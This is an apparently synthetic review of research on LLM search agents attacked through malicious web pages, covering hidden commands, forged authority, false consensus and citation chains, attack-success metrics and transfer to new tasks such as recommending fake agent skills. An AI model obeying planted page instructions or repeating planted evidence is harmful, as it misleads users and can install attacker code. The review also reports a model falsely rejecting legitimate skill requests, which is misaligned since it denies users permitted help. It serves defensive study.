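# Whether language models that resist malicious search results stay robust in unfamiliar settings

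## How malicious web content reaches a language model, and what counts as an unfamiliar setting

A search agent is a language model connected to a search tool. It takes a user's question, looks up pages, and writes an answer or takes an action based on what it finds. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer a search mode. Anyone can publish on the open web, so some of the pages a search agent reads come from people who want it to recommend their product, send the user to a particular site, or take an action the user never asked for. Adversarial content is text that someone places in a source to change the agent's output in these ways.

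Developers and outside researchers test how well models resist malicious web content, and on some tests few or no attacks now succeed against the best models. It is less clear whether this resistance carries over to unfamiliar settings. A model can do well on one test and badly on another where the task, the form of the content or how it reaches the model has changed.

### From query to answer

Suppose a user asks a language model which air purifier to buy for a small bedroom. In the process described in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a search query, which may differ from the user's words. The search service returns a ranked list of results, at most ten in the paper's set-up. Each result has a URL, a title, a snippet (the short summary under the title) and, where the software can fetch it, the text of the page. The model then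 either answers or searches again, perhaps for the price of replacement filters. Once it stops searching, it combines what it has read into a recommendation, which most users will read without ever looking at the list.

The program around the model, called the scaffold, determines how much of the search the model controls. In the simplest scaffold that *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested, the program sends the user's exact words to the search engine and passes the results to the model. Others let the model choose its own queries or run long research jobs with many searches.

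An outsider can write nearly every field of a search result. The owner of a page chooses its title, body and domain name, so the URL can resemble that of an institute. The owner also supplies the description from which a search engine may draw the snippet, which need not match the page. In Chen and colleagues' collection of ordinary results, about 30% had only a snippet because paywalls and anti-scraping measures blocked the extraction software. In those cases, the model has no page text to compare with the snippet. A page's code can also hold text that a browser never displays but that extraction software picks up. One person can also publish several pages that appear to come from different people.

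Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot alter the search engine's ranking method, write on government, university or Wikipedia pages, or see the agent's private instructions or memory. They also assume that the attacker's page reaches the search results, so their figures describe what happens once the model receives the page, not how hard it is to get the page into the results.

Unreliable pages appear in search results even without an attacker. Dong and colleagues sampled 8,933 top-ranked results for the sort of queries users type, and found that 380 of them (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly poor sites. They also asked a model 1,000 health questions, first without search and then with it. Its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unverified treatment. They cite a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken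 from an unreliable GitHub page. A company whose assistant reads only its own documents can check them and remove errors, but nobody can do that for the web.

### Instructions and evidence

The current concern dates to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work had mostly assumed that the user typed the hostile prompt. Greshake and colleagues showed that someone with no access to an application could plant a prompt in material the application would later retrieve, which they called indirect prompt injection. They explained that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. In their demonstration on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, text hidden from human visitors to a web page could steer the assistant when a user opened it beside that page.

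OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, contains a mild example. A web page includes a note asking language models to put a "Read more" link to a certain address in their replies. An agent that adds the link, which the user did not want, is following a third party's instruction.

Evidence manipulation works without giving the model any instructions. In the air purifier example, the agent might find three pages styled as a testing institute, a news site and a forum thread. All three report that the Norvane 2, an invented product, came first in a comparison, but one person wrote them all and no comparison took place. If the agent recommends the Norvane 2, it has done what the user asked, but has relied on fake evidence. Researchers use the term "endorsement" for cases where a model repeats a planted claim to the user as its own recommendation.

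Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of content by using the same invisible parts of the same pages to hide either commands addressed to the agent or made-up facts written in the third person. On Gemini 3 Flash, the commands succeeded in 1 of 44 cases and the made-up facts in 8 of 44. The other twelve models resisted both almost completely, so the difference comes largely from one model. Even so, it shows that a model can resist planted instructions and still accept planted evidence.

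Evidence manipulation has no sharp boundary. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), researchers misled search agents using only true pages. The pages supported the answer to a similar question, and the agents wrongly applied that evidence to the question they had been asked. Long-form research agents have a related weakness. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), researchers gave such agents misleading documents and counted how often the false conclusion ended up in the final report. The rate varied with how authoritative the institution behind a document appeared and with the stage of the research at which the document was introduced. The document's rank in the search results made little difference.

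### How models learn to rank instructions by source

The main remedy that developers train into models deals with instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed that a model should rank instructions by source. The system message, which the application's builder writes, ranks first, followed by the user's messages and then the output of tools, including search results. In one example, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night. The first search result contains an order to email the user's conversation history to someone, and the second gives the score. The model should report the score and ignore the order.

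To teach this, they took examples of a model browsing the web and had a second model insert instructions into the search results. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce the answer it would have given without the inserted text. They left out injections that arrive through tools other than browsing, to test whether the training generalised. It did, at least in part, and robustness rose by up to 34% across the kinds of attack they had kept out of training. The trained model also refused some harmless requests, mostly ones they had built to look like attacks.

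OpenAI has since added a level for developers. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the current order (system, developer, user, tool) as a rule for narrowing down the permissible responses. Start with the set $B_0$ of all possible responses. Go down the ranks, and let $C_i$ be the set of responses that would satisfy the instructions at rank $i$. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

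An instruction counts only if the model can satisfy it together with everything above it. If it can't, it drops out.

Read literally, this rule would allow the "Read more" link, since a reply can both answer the user's question and contain the link. The *Model Spec* is stricter because it gives tool outputs no authority by default. A user or developer can delegate some authority to them, for example when a programmer asks a coding assistant to follow the notes in a project's files. OpenAI adds that a random web page deserves no trust.

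Neither version of the rule applies to the Norvane 2 case. A false test report contains no instruction, so it contributes no $C_i$ and there is no conflict to resolve. A model could follow the hierarchy perfectly and still recommend the product. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for Claude, covers both cases in different terms. It instructs the model to treat instructions inside search results as information, not as commands, and separately to be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. That scepticism requires judgement, because ranking the system message above the web page does not help a model decide which of two web pages is right.

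Ordinary training data reinforces the deliberate training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that conversations in that data nearly always show the model following system instructions, so the model learns to weigh text by its label. If a program puts a stranger's text under a more trusted label, the same words therefore gain influence.

### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test cases containing an attack in which the attack achieves its goal. A lower rate is safer. The goal must be specific enough to judge as met or not met. Chen and colleagues have another language model judge whether the final answer recommends the planted product or service. Dong and colleagues also use a model as judge, with a checklist for each case, and found that human reviewers agreed with it more than 95% of the time. Some papers, including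 Guo and colleagues', report robustness instead, where higher is better.

An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without a clean baseline, which is a run of the same tasks through the same system with no malicious content planted. A model might recommend the attacker's product even in the clean run because the product is good. The clean run also shows whether a model gets a low ASR by refusing to recommend anything or by dismissing legitimate products as fakes. The ASR alone does not measure this second failure, called false rejection.

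Dong and colleagues keep a case only if a trial agent produces the bad outcome when the planted page is present but not when it is absent. This is sensible, because cases that no agent could fail would make every agent look safe. But their attack success rate (ASR) therefore covers only cases where the attack has already worked on at least one agent, so it doesn't measure the chance that a given user will be misled on a given day.

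### What can change, and how to measure the difference

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it now handles. Researchers call the new cases out-of-distribution. For search agents, at least six things can shift.

| What changes | A familiar case | An unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of content | A hidden order to add a link | Several pages that falsely agree |
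| Task | Recommending a product | Summarising research on a treatment |
| Action at stake | A sentence of advice | Installing software |
| Channel | A search result | An email or a chat message |
| Scaffold | One search, then an answer | Many searches, with notes carried forward |
| Model version | The release that was tested | Its successor, under the same product name |

These aspects of a setting tend to change together. A test that switches from product advice to software installation changes both the task and the action at stake, so if the attack success rate rises, we can't tell which change caused it. Chen and colleagues' comparison of hidden commands with hidden facts is informative because they kept the page and the hiding place the same.

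The transfer gap puts a number on the difference, for one model in two settings:

$$\text{transfer gap} = \text{ASR}_{\text{new}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{familiar}}$$

In an invented example, a model recommends household products and endorses the planted product in 4 of 200 test cases with planted pages, an ASR of 2%. The testers then have the same model recommend accounting software, using the same kind of planted page. It endorses the planted program in 9 of 50 cases, or 18%, so the transfer gap is 16 percentage points.

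In the clean baselines, where nothing is planted, the model never names the household product, but it names the accounting program in 3 of 50 runs (6%) because the program exists and some real reviewers like it. Subtracting each baseline from the matching ASR leaves 12% in the new setting and 2% in the familiar one, so about 10 points of the gap are plausibly due to the attack. With 9 successes in only 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the new ASR is wide, from roughly 10% to 31%. A gap can be negative if the model handles the new setting better.

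A change of model version needs separate treatment because the formula holds the model fixed. Comparing the two versions on the same cases tests whether the older version's result still holds for the newer one.

### Unfamiliar to whom?

Ideally, an unfamiliar setting would be unlike anything in the model's training. Outsiders can rarely check this, because developers rarely publish their training data. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec is not a full account of how the company trains its models. It also acknowledges that no training process covers every situation, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new setting. Most studies therefore use "unfamiliar" in a weaker sense, to mean absent from a particular test or training set that the researchers know about.

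*IH-Challenge* comes closer to the ideal than most, since OpenAI released the data. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini on it and then ran the model on tests from elsewhere. Even these tests may not be entirely unfamiliar. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that two of their out-of-distribution tests, Gandalf Password and TensorTrust, contain tasks similar to the training ones, and GPT-5-Mini had already learned from other data before the fine-tuning. If a supposedly new test resembles something in that undisclosed data, the transfer gap will look too small. If the new test is simply harder, the gap will look like a failure to generalise, even though a model unfamiliar with both settings would have struggled just as much.

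A shift that merely happens is also different from one produced by an attacker looking for weak points. Dong and colleagues write one unreliable page for each case and show it to every agent without tailoring it, so an average over the new cases is a reasonable summary. An attacker who can watch how a model responds and revise the attack does not care about the average. When Guo and colleagues paid people to attack their fine-tuned model, only about 0.4% of attempts succeeded, but the attackers kept trying and eventually succeeded on 11.7% of the tasks. A small transfer gap on fixed pages therefore does not limit what a persistent attacker can achieve.

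## Simulated search tests that vary the kind of malicious content

Most researchers who test how a model handles malicious pages simulate the attack. They run real searches, save the results, insert one or more pages of their own, and see what the model answers. Publishing a malicious page and waiting for search engines to pick it up would put real users at risk, and nobody could repeat the test under the same conditions because search results change from day to day. In a simulation, the question and the genuine results stay the same, so researchers can swap a page of commands for a page of false facts and measure the difference.

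### How the simulation works

Dong and colleagues start with a question an ordinary user might ask. Their program fetches the top five Google results and adds a planted page at the end. The page appears only in the agent's first search, so any later search returns genuine results. GPT-4.1-mini writes the page from guidelines and gives it a current date. The same model judges the agent's answer. The researchers run each case three times because the answers vary.

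Chen and colleagues named their test SearchGEO, after generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will use them. Their planted pages replace the top result or the top three. If the software finds that an agent's query is close enough to a saved one, it returns the saved list of results with the planted pages in it. Otherwise, it runs a live search and returns clean results. An agent that only rephrases its question will therefore keep getting the planted pages.

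In both designs the planted page always reaches the model, which a real attacker can't count on. Other set-up details also affect the results. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, Dong and colleagues measured an ASR of 94.6% when the planted page came first in the list and 90.5% when it came last. The rate also rose when they asked for more persuasive pages, and when they inserted the page in the agent's third search instead of its first. They chose the milder settings for their main test. Percentages from SafeSearch and SearchGEO are therefore comparable only within each test.

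### Five kinds of risk

SafeSearch has 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks. In the advertisement cases, a page promotes a product, for example when the user asks about antivirus software. In the bias cases, the page supports a stereotype. In the harmful output cases, the user asks for something like a homemade pesticide recipe and the page gives dangerous advice. In the prompt injection cases, the page contains instructions to include certain information in the answer. In the misinformation cases, the page makes a false claim, such as that a new migraine drug is linked to liver damage.

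Dong and colleagues tested 17 models, all from 2025. The table gives the ASR, in percent, for agents that choose their own searches.

| Risk | Average of 17 models | GPT-5 | Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 45.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 47.8 |
| Bias | 47.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 18.9 |
| Harmful output | 47.0 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 21.1 |
| Prompt injection | 45.5 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 63.3 |
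| Misinformation | 61.4 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 29.4 |
| All cases | 49.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 36.1 |

Claude-Sonnet-4.5's overall attack success rate of 4.6% was the lowest for any model in any agent program tested. GPT-5 resisted every injection, but it produced the harmful output in 13.3% of harmful-output tests and repeated the misinformation in 8.3% of misinformation tests. Testing only injections would have given it a perfect score. With only 60 injection cases, however, an attack with a true success rate of around 5% could still fail every time.

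Misinformation was the worst category on average and for 12 of the 17 models individually. The design of the test cases may partly explain this. Dong and colleagues set each threat after the models' training data ends, so the models can't check the claims from memory. If a claim is also about an invented drug, the genuine search results won't mention it. But an agent asked to recommend antivirus software can compare the planted review with many genuine ones.

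The filter described in the previous section, which drops any case that fails to mislead a trial agent, also removes a larger share of some categories than others. Dong and colleagues had to generate 192 advertisement cases, 318 misinformation cases and 883 injection cases to get 60 of each. The remaining injections were a small, unusually effective minority. Without the filter, the gap between injection and misinformation would probably have been wider.

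The choice of trial agent also affects the results. Dong and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and later grouped new advertisement cases by which model each had fooled. GPT-5-mini failed on 6.2% of the cases that had fooled only Qwen3-8B, and on 30.9% of those that had fooled GPT-5-mini itself at a lower reasoning setting. A strong model's failure rate may therefore be low partly because the test was built from attacks that work on weak models.

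### Six versions of one attack

The SafeSearch categories differ in the user's question and the harm as well as the type of content. SearchGEO gives a tighter comparison because it tests every query with every version of the attack. It has 44 queries, 11 each on health, finance, legal problems and consumer technology. For each query, the attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular invented product or service. Chen and colleagues ran 13 models on one clean version and six attacked versions of each query, which makes 264 attacked cases per model.

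| Version | What the planted results contain | Average ASR (%) | Gemini-3-Flash ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands | One neutral page with invisible orders to the agent | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Hidden facts | The same page with invisible made-up findings | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| Misleading snippet | A summary that praises the product above a page that never mentions it | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Forged authority | One page that looks like a study or an expert's advice | 14.2 | 27.3 |
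| False consensus | Three pages of different kinds that agree | 24.8 | 72.7 |
| Citation chain | A forged authority, a review that cites it, and a forum thread that cites both | 37.2 | 65.9 |

Overall rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude-Sonnet-4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini-3-Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. After Chen and colleagues corrected one mistake by the judge, no model had recommended the attacker's product in the clean runs, so these rates need no baseline adjustment.

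Eleven of the 13 models scored exactly 0% on hidden commands, but the same eleven ranged from 0% to 61.4% on the citation chain. A test with only hidden commands would have given all eleven the same perfect score and concealed nearly all the differences between them.

A model's results on one of the two strongest attacks don't predict its results on the other well, even though both attacks use three visible pages that support the same product. Kimi-K2.6 recommended the product in 2.3% of false-consensus cases and 29.5% of citation-chain cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash recommended it less often than Gemini-3.1-Pro on false consensus (34.1% against 52.3%) but more often on the citation chain (61.4% against 50.0%).

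Success rates also varied widely with the subject of the question. Averaged over the models, the citation chain succeeded in 18.2% of finance cases and 65.7% of consumer technology cases.

The two most resistant models seem to resist in different ways. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 often pointed out that the planted results looked coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4-mini rarely searched more than once, so Chen and colleagues suggest that it relies on knowledge from training. If they are right, its resistance should weaken where it has little such knowledge, and in their side test with installable agent skills, it accepted nearly every fake.

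### More sources, or more convincing ones

False consensus uses three pages where forged authority uses one, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the number of pages explained the difference. On Gemini-3-Flash, false consensus succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Extra copies of a single forged study made almost no difference, and the position of the three sources in the list had no reliable effect. The model appears to have responded to the number of sources that looked separate, not to repetition.

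This check covered only the most vulnerable of the 13 models, so the size of the effect may not hold for the others. Each added source was also of a new type (an institution, a forum, a news site), so the test can't separate the effect of the number of sources from the effect of their variety.

Other agents accept a false claim so often after seeing one fabricated search result that adding more raises the rate only a little. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) varied how many of an agent's ten search results were fabricated. The agents accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time with one fabricated result and at least 98.0% with five or more.

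In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the number of planted pages constant and varied how convincing they looked. They built a closed collection of about 72,000 real web pages and added 770 pages promoting invented brands. In the plainest version, a personal or community post asserted that the brand was good. The second version put the same claim in buying guides and reviews, and the third added ratings, certificates and test reports. Ten models answered 120 shopping questions under each version. They saw only page titles and addresses at first and had to choose which pages to open.

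Bi and colleagues counted how often agents that had come across the invented brand recommended it, even weakly. Averaged over the ten models, the rate was 43% for bare assertions, 48% for guides and reviews, and 51% with the added certificates and reports. The change varied widely by model. Claude-Opus-4.8's rate rose from 29.7% to 51.6%, while Kimi-K3's stayed between 32% and 38%.

They also had a judge model score, from 0 to 2, whether the agent recognised that the evidence was unreliable. The average score fell from 1.02 for bare assertions to 0.33 for the most elaborate pages, a much steeper change than the one in recommendations. Some agents evidently left the brand out without noticing anything wrong with the evidence for it.

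These rates are much higher than SearchGEO's. GPT-5.6-sol, a newer OpenAI model than the GPT-5.4-mini that scored 0.8% there, recommended the invented brand in 33.3% of cases based only on unsupported assertions. This difference is not a transfer gap, because the models differ. The questions differ too, since Bi and colleagues asked only about shopping, and SearchGEO's citation chain worked best on consumer technology. Still, the result makes it hard to read the near-zero scores in SearchGEO as a general property of the companies' models.

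### Influence that the success rate misses

The ASR counts an answer as safe if it doesn't recommend the attacker's product, even if the attack changed the answer in other ways. For example, the answer might describe the product favourably or drop a warning that the clean answer contained.

To measure this, Chen and colleagues had the judge place each answer on a scale from 0 (it matches a reference answer) to 1 (the attacker's claim has taken over completely). A neutral mention of the product scores 0.25. They then subtracted the score of the same model's clean answer to the same question:

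$$\Delta\text{OSS} = \text{OSS}_{\text{attack}} - \text{OSS}_{\text{clean}}$$

OSS stands for output shift score. The subtraction is necessary because clean answers don't always score 0. In some health cases, for example, the reference answer was more cautious than current medical guidelines, so a good answer appeared to favor the attacker's position. If the attack fails but the score still rises by at least 0.3, Chen and colleagues call it a silent shift. Suppose a model's clean answer scores 0.05, and its answer with the planted pages scores 0.40 without recommending the product. The 0.35 rise is a silent shift, even though the attack counts as a failure in the ASR.

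Silent shifts made up 15.0% of the failed citation-chain attacks, 9.6% of the failed forged-authority attacks and 8.8% of the failed false-consensus attacks. Claude-Sonnet-4.6, which had an attack success rate of zero, had silent shifts in 8 of 264 cases.

Some of these shifts must be noise, since a model can word its answer differently from one run to the next. The hidden-command attacks give a rough estimate of how much. They almost never succeeded and on average moved answers slightly away from the attacker's goal, yet 2.5% of them still crossed the threshold. Claude-Sonnet-4.6's 3.0% is barely higher than that, while the rate for citation chains is 15.0%. The ASR therefore does seem to understate the effect of citation chains.

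A model asked to check its own answers would not reliably catch the ones corrupted by an attack. Chen and colleagues had two models rate the credibility of answers to product questions where the attack had succeeded, without telling either model about the attack. An outside model gave an average of 0.30 out of 1, while the model that had written the answer gave 0.61.

### True pages that answer a different question

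All these attacks plant false claims. *Lazy Grounding* describes a failure that even a perfect fact-checker would not stop, because every planted page is true. In one example, a user asks which film officially won the Best Picture Oscar in a year when the presenters first announced the wrong film. The agent finds a page that correctly names the film first announced, and gives that film as the winner.

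To produce many such cases, the researchers took questions from four existing benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 alter each one slightly so that its answer changed. They checked that the new answer was right for the altered question and wrong for the original. They then asked the agent the original question, added pages that answered the altered one to its search results, and counted how often the agent gave the altered question's answer.

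Three models were tested on all four benchmarks, with 100 questions in each. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for long searches, had the worst result. Its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 69.3% to 52.0%, and it gave the altered question's answer 27.0% of the time.

GPT-5 mini was one of the safest models in SafeSearch, where it nearly always rejected unreliable pages and had an ASR of 4.9% when it chose its own searches. Here, reliable pages misled it fairly easily. Its accuracy fell by between 6 and 12 points on each benchmark, and it gave the altered question's answer in 15% to 29% of runs. The fall in accuracy is the safer figure to use, because a model that is already struggling with a question may give any answer it finds. The questions are also much harder than those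 in SafeSearch, so the type of content isn't the only thing that changed.

Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, was the most vulnerable model in SearchGEO and the least affected here. It lost at most about 5 points on any benchmark and gained 9 on one, apparently because it used some of the planted facts as clues. The researchers examined 100 of its runs on another benchmark. Planted pages appeared in its search results every time, but it opened one in only 2 runs, compared with 74 for Tongyi DeepResearch. SearchGEO delivers a page's text with the search result whenever the text is available, so being selective about which pages to open would give no protection there.

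The researchers also told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question's conditions in mind and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported. This reduced the share of wrongly transferred answers from 20.7% to 14.3% on one benchmark without reducing accuracy in clean runs. Some of the errors therefore come from carelessness that a prompt can correct, but most of the errors remained.

### Who writes the pages and who judges the answers

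SafeSearch and SearchGEO each use an OpenAI model both to write the planted pages and to judge the answers, and OpenAI models are among the best performers in both. The judge might be lenient with answers from its own family, and models might find it easier or harder to see through pages written in a familiar style.

The worry about the judge seems minor for SafeSearch. Dong and colleagues gave the same 500 answers to five judges from four model families, and the ASRs all fell between 45.0% and 47.4%. Having Gemini-2.5-Flash write the pages instead raised the ASR by 4.4 points for one agent and 1.4 for another, which is small compared with the differences between models.

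Chen and colleagues' checks are weaker. Claude-Opus-4.7 rejudged a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's answers and agreed with the original verdict every time. When Claude-Opus-4.7 rewrote some of the planted pages, at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's results changed. But GPT-5.4-mini resists nearly everything in SearchGEO, so the two judges had little to disagree about and its score had little room to improve. The checks do suggest that GPT-5.4-mini wasn't relying on recognising the style of its own pages. They don't show whether Claude-Sonnet-4.6, for instance, would still score zero against pages written by a Claude model or a skilled human.

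Human reviewers checked all of SearchGEO's planted pages, removing repeated phrases and replacing invented brand names that turned out to belong to real products. But nobody tailored the pages to a particular model, so the low scores measure resistance to competent but generic fakes.

### Does training cover commands better than evidence?

Chen and colleagues explain their results by arguing that developers' safety training, like the instruction hierarchy, deals mainly with instructions and leaves the model to weigh false evidence as it would any other evidence.

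The SafeSearch results fit this fairly well. Of the 17 models, 15 had a lower ASR on prompt injection than on misinformation when they chose their own searches. Qwen3-8B did equally badly on both. Only Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 did worse on injection, with an ASR of 63.3% compared with 29.4% on misinformation. An earlier version of that model had scored 76.5% on injection and 85.0% on misinformation, so the ASR fell by 55.6 points on misinformation but only 13.2 on injection. Models can evidently develop resistance to the two kinds of content separately, and they don't always become resistant to commands first.

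SearchGEO's comparison of hidden commands with hidden facts is more direct, since only the wording of the invisible text changes. Across all 13 models, the commands succeeded in 2 of 572 cases (0.3%) and the facts in 14. This fits the explanation, but three Gemini models account for 12 of the 14, and both rates are far below the 37.2% for citation chains. Most of the increase came when the false evidence was visible, looked authoritative and seemed to have support from elsewhere. SearchGEO has no version in which three visible, official-looking pages give the agent commands, so we can't say how much of the difference between 0.3% and 37.2% comes from using evidence instead of commands and how much from better presentation.

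Other studies can't fill this gap. Bi and colleagues planted only false evidence, and *Is Deep Research Reliable?* likewise excludes injected instructions by design.

Another, simpler explanation is that false claims are harder to detect. A command aimed at the agent looks out of place on a web page, so a model can reject it immediately, but a false claim often looks just like a true one, and the model has to find something that contradicts it. False evidence might therefore remain harder to resist even if developers trained models equally on both.

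*DRNOISE* (2026) supports this view. Researchers wrote 100 questions about invented business records, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. No single record gives the answer, but an agent can work it out by combining several. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer outright. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and the average number of searches per question fell from 7.1 to 4.5.

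The researchers then made the correct answer easier to find. In the single run used for these follow-up tests, GPT-5.4 got 12 of the 100 questions right with the false document present. When they replaced some of the scattered records with a report that plainly stated the correct answer, it got 63 right. When they gave it all the records at once, so it didn't need to search, it got 91 right with the false document still there. GPT-5.4 could usually recognize the false claim when it had the contrary evidence, but in the ordinary runs it tended to stop before collecting that evidence.

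The model's answers also depended partly on the false document's apparent source. On questions it had answered correctly without the document, it switched to the false answer 84.0% of the time when the document was a trade magazine review, and 54.3% of the time when it was a hesitant, anonymous forum post. Presenting the document as an official audit had no more effect than presenting it as a magazine review.

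Stopping the search too early can't fully explain these failures, though. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) put a single false result at the top of the search list, and accuracy collapsed in every leading model tested, even though the models used their tools about as often as before. Some runs failed after very few searches and others after a great many. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers, so a user would have had no warning.

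Bi and colleagues found that extra checking gave agents only limited protection. Under ordinary instructions, agents that had come across an invented brand looked for and found independent evidence about it in only about 2% of runs. A prompt that warned them about planted content raised this to 17%. With this prompt, the agents checked equally often whichever version of the pages they saw, but they still recommended the brand in 28.6% of cases after bare assertions and in 38.6% after the most elaborate pages.

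These findings make it likely that false evidence is harder to resist partly because it takes work to refute, and that gaps in training are at most one more cause. Researchers could measure the role of training by testing a model before and after it learns to ignore malicious commands. GPT-5-Mini would be a good candidate because Guo and colleagues have already fine-tuned a version for this purpose. Both versions would see commands and false evidence on pages matched in number, visibility and apparent authority. If the training improved resistance to commands but didn't change resistance to false evidence, Chen and colleagues' explanation would have much stronger support. None of the studies above made that comparison.

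## The same model given a different kind of task

The most direct way to test whether a model's resistance carries over is to give a model that did well on one task a different one. Chen and colleagues did this with the two safest models in SearchGEO, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, which had recommended the attacker's product in 0 and 2 of 264 attacked cases. In a side test, both models had to recommend an agent skill, which is an installable file of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability. Bad advice can do more damage here because a user who follows it gives an attacker's instructions to an agent that may be able to send email or spend money.

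### Recommending a skill instead of a product

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that users extend with skills. Chen and colleagues used ten questions requesting an OpenClaw skill for a high-stakes job, such as booking flights without supervision. They ran each question once with genuine search results and once with three planted pages of different kinds, all recommending the same non-existent skill. In the main test, this false-consensus attack succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini in 1 of 44 ordinary queries (2.3%).

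This time GPT-5.4-mini recommended the fake skill in all ten cases and gave the exact command to install it. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 never recommended it. Chen and colleagues then repeated the attack with skills for two other systems, Anthropic's Skills and an open-source agent called Hermes, and added a third model, GPT-5.5. The table shows how many fake skills each model recommended. The six OpenClaw cases come from the original ten.

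| Skills for | Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Anthropic Skills | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Hermes Agent | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Total | 0 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

GPT-5.4-mini's attack success rate across these 18 cases is 94.4%, so its transfer gap is 92 percentage points. The sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. GPT-5.5 was not in the main test, so it has no score from a familiar setting for comparison.

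The result also holds for attacks that don't use false consensus. Chen and colleagues tried four other attacks on four OpenClaw questions each. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the fake skill in all 16 cases and GPT-5.5 in 15. One of these attacks hides its text from human readers. It failed against GPT-5.4-mini in all 88 cases on ordinary queries but worked on all four OpenClaw questions.

In the clean runs, GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable, suitably qualified answer to all ten questions. It therefore doesn't recommend doubtful skills by default, and did so in the other runs because of the planted pages.

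### Claude's refusals when nobody is attacking

Claude-Sonnet-4.6's score of zero doesn't show whether it could tell a real OpenClaw skill from a fake one, because it gave no useful answer to any of the ten OpenClaw questions even when all the search results were genuine. In eight of those cases, it falsely rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of installing a skill for it. With the planted pages, it refused all ten questions again.

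The false rejections depended partly on what the skill would do. Chen and colleagues rewrote four of the questions so that the skill would only read information, for example by summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude falsely rejected none of these, although it still gave no useful answer to three of them. Eight of the ten original questions had drawn false rejections, so at least two of these four had been falsely rejected before the rewrite. The name OpenClaw alone was therefore not enough to trigger a rejection.

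Chen and colleagues also found no false rejections in three clean questions about Hermes and eight about ordinary developer tools, and suggest that the problem is specific to OpenClaw. Three Hermes questions are too few to establish this, because a model that falsely rejected half of all Hermes requests would still accept all three one time in eight. If the finding holds, the Hermes cases are better evidence of judgement than the OpenClaw ones, because Claude recommended none of the six fakes even though it did not dismiss Hermes itself.

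A much larger study with no attacker ranked the two models in the opposite order. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 requests for skills to 12 combinations of models and agent programs. A third of the requests came from developer forums, and the rest described real published skills. The researchers looked for every recommended name in the skill registries and on GitHub. Of the distinct names from Claude-Sonnet-4.6, 49.4% did not exist, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. This is a security problem because someone could publish a malicious skill under a made-up name that a model keeps recommending.

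GPT-5.4-mini's advantage came partly from naming no skill for 52.5% of the requests, against 26.6% for Claude. The advantage also shrank inside agent programs, where between 23% and 26% of the skill names it gave were invented. In Claude Code, 34.6% of the names Claude gave were invented, but it named a skill for fewer than one request in ten.

Both models could search the web, and the researchers had told them to do so before naming anything. Searching helped little because a query for an invented name such as "text-editor-tool" returns many pages about text editors. Those pages show that the phrase has a meaning, but they don't show that anyone has published a skill with that name.

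The same model rejects real skills in one study and invents skills in the other. One likely reason is that neither model had learned about these skills, because the training data of both ends before December 2025, when Anthropic published the skills standard. When Yuan and colleagues asked seven models directly whether particular skills existed, the models said no about 90% of the time and recognised only 10% to 14% of the real ones. A model that doesn't know may deny that a skill exists when the question raises doubt, and make up a name when the prompt calls for one. Newer training data doesn't remove the problem. Claude-Opus-4.7, whose training data includes the standard, still invented 36.7% of its names when it had no web search.

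### Why GPT-5.4-mini stopped resisting

Chen and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-5.4-mini relies on what it learned in training would explain the skill results well. When a user asks about password managers, the model already knows several good ones that it can recommend instead of an unknown name. It probably knows few or no OpenClaw skills, so it has little to recommend in place of the planted one.

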